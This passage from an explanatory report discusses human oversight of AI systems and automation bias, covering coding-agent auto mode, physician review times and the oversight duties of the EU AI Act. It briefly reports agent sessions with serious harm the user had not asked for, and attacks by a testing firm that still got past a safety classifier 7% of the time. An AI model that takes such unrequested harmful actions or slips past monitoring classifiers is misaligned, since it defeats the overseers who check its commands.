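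Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results from the planted commands, because developers chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

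The classifier also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, designed attacks to get past it, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. When it wrongly approves a command, that command now runs without anyone seeing it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice focuses human attention on fewer cases, but it depends on developers recognising which changes are high-stakes before they switch the checks off.

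### Measuring time and errors together

Festor and colleagues measured both review time and errors caught in a simulated intensive-care ward. Physicians took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient and said they would stop 83% of the unsafe treatments. The Cigna records don't include the number of errors caught, and Anthropic's test doesn't include review times.

But the researchers set that pace, not a hospital. A physician who spent 5.4 minutes on each patient would need 108 minutes to review 20. A hospital that allowed only 40 minutes would cut each review to two minutes, and its physicians might miss more unsafe doses.

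An organisation could measure how long its operators spend on each case by recording when they open it and when they decide, and how well they catch errors by planting a few. It should look at the spread of times as well as the average. Suppose an operator approves 95 cases in two seconds each and spends five minutes on each of five others. The average is about 17 seconds, but no case took close to that. If the errors are among the 95 quick approvals, spending even longer on the other five would raise the average without catching them.

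### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware that they may be prone to automation bias.

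Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per hour, or requires an organisation to measure how many errors its operators catch.

A regulator could still argue that the text implicitly requires enough time for review. Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, and a person with one second per case can hardly interpret an output or decide to override it. "Support" under Article 26 could include enough colleagues to keep the queue manageable. The judge in the Cigna case reasoned similarly about an insurance plan that promised a doctor's decision without specifying how long it should take.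 But an organisation could reply that it had trained its operators about automation bias and given them an override button, and the text specifies no review time that would settle the dispute. Such training is a weak remedy by itself, since the training Skitka tested did not reduce omission errors.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm the result before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for border control and policing where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover systems that only verify that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates that compare travellers with their passport photographs. It also doesn't specify how long either person's check must take, so two hurried approvals might formally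 satisfy it.

Most of the systems described above would fall outside these duties even if their operators worked in Europe. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but not the denial of individual claims. A matching list written entirely by people also probably isn't an AI system under the Act's definition. General coding agents aren't among the listed high-risk uses either.

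The duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an EU amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date. For high-risk AI built into other regulated products, the Portuguese law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028, so the Act's oversight rules probably won't apply until then to a hospital whose diagnostic AI is part of a medical device.
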